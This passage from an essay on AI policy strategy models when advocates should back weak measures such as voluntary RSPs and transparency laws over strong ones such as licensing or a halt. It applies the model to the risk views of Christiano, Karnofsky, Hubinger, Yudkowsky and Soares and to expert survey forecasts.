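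*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes another rule for bad odds from card games. A losing player should look for "outs", the cards that could still win, and play as if one of them will come. Its examples of outs include AI governance that buys time or makes companies race less. Under this rule, a pessimist would ask whether a transparency law belongs to any believable route to survival. It might if it gives a regulator the evidence needed to stop a company. If nobody can describe such a route, the law offers only its small benefit.

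### Where particular people come out

Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction assumed international regulation, so it describes something closer to the strong measure. It therefore doesn't seem to put him in the first of the three worked cases, where w is 90% and the other values don't affect the result. For a voluntary policy alone, his position depended on s1 being at least as high as s0, which he believed.

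Christiano's estimate also left out some of the danger. A commenter asked whether a very good RSP would reduce the 15% chance he gave to humanity ruining its future in some other way during rapid technological change, for instance through a permanent dystopia. He didn't think an RSP could do that, or that many AI policies could. Suppose the risk that an RSP addresses is also 15%, and that the two risks add up. An excellent RSP that cut the risk it addresses tenfold would lower the total from 30% to 16.5%, a reduction of only 45%.

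By September 2026 Christiano was more worried. He saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In the model, the short timeline affects when to accept the weaker proposal, because it lowers the value of any law that would take years to pass. The higher risk alone does not affect that decision.

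Karnofsky's range for the probability of a world run by misaligned AI, 10% to 90%, is wide, but all of it lies above the 2.7% line, where r hardly affects the choice. His expectation that weak measures will remove a worthwhile share of the risk, and his view that they are fairly unlikely to displace strong ones, matter more. If w is 20%, he could be badly wrong about displacement and still be right to back weak measures, but if w is 5%, he has to be nearly right about it.

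Hubinger is alarmed about existential risk but has still argued for a compromise. He now puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His case for RSPs always depended on regulation following them, so in the model it rests on s1.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. On that view, r is close to 1 unless someone prevents it from being built, and w is close to zero for a law that makes companies publish their safety plans. They should therefore back the law only if it doesn't make a halt less likely. Anyone who shared their view of w would reach the same conclusion.

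Someone with an r below 1% will probably reject the strong measure because of its cost, but may still want the weak one for other reasons. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Incident reports and whistleblower protections could reduce harms of that size even if they didn't reduce the risk of extinction. This person and a worried advocate can therefore support the same bill, though they will disagree when somebody proposes to strengthen it.

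### Which inputs the evidence constrains

We have more evidence about w than about the other variables, at least for voluntary policies. These policies have produced real safeguards at Anthropic, but companies have revised their promises, and the best framework scored 34%. A w of 90% is very hard to defend for such a policy. Values of 5% and 20% are both still possible, and the difference between them is large enough to change the decision.

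Advocates can estimate p and q reasonably well late in a campaign, by counting votes and asking the governor's office, but early on they are guessing. California's record gives some idea of s0 for a bill like SB 1047. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A licensing law or a halt would be a much bigger step than restricting one release, so either is probably less likely by that date.

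Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. The order came too late to count as restricting a release, but it shows that a government can act suddenly, without a new statute.

Whether s1 is above or below s0 matters most in close cases, and the evidence on displacement doesn't settle it. Some forecasters expected early restrictions because Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they read as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected governments to hold back because companies' restraint would replace state action. The same voluntary decision could therefore raise or lower s1, depending on which officials were responding to it.

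S and c are still guesses because no country has halted frontier AI development, so nobody has measured how much risk a halt removes or how much it costs. Estimates of r are also guesses, despite the surveys, but a large error in r would not change most choices between a weak and a strong measure. An advocate with a week to prepare would do better to find out what the bill would make companies do, whether it needs another supporter, and which legislators would use it as a reason to stop there than to refine an estimate of r.
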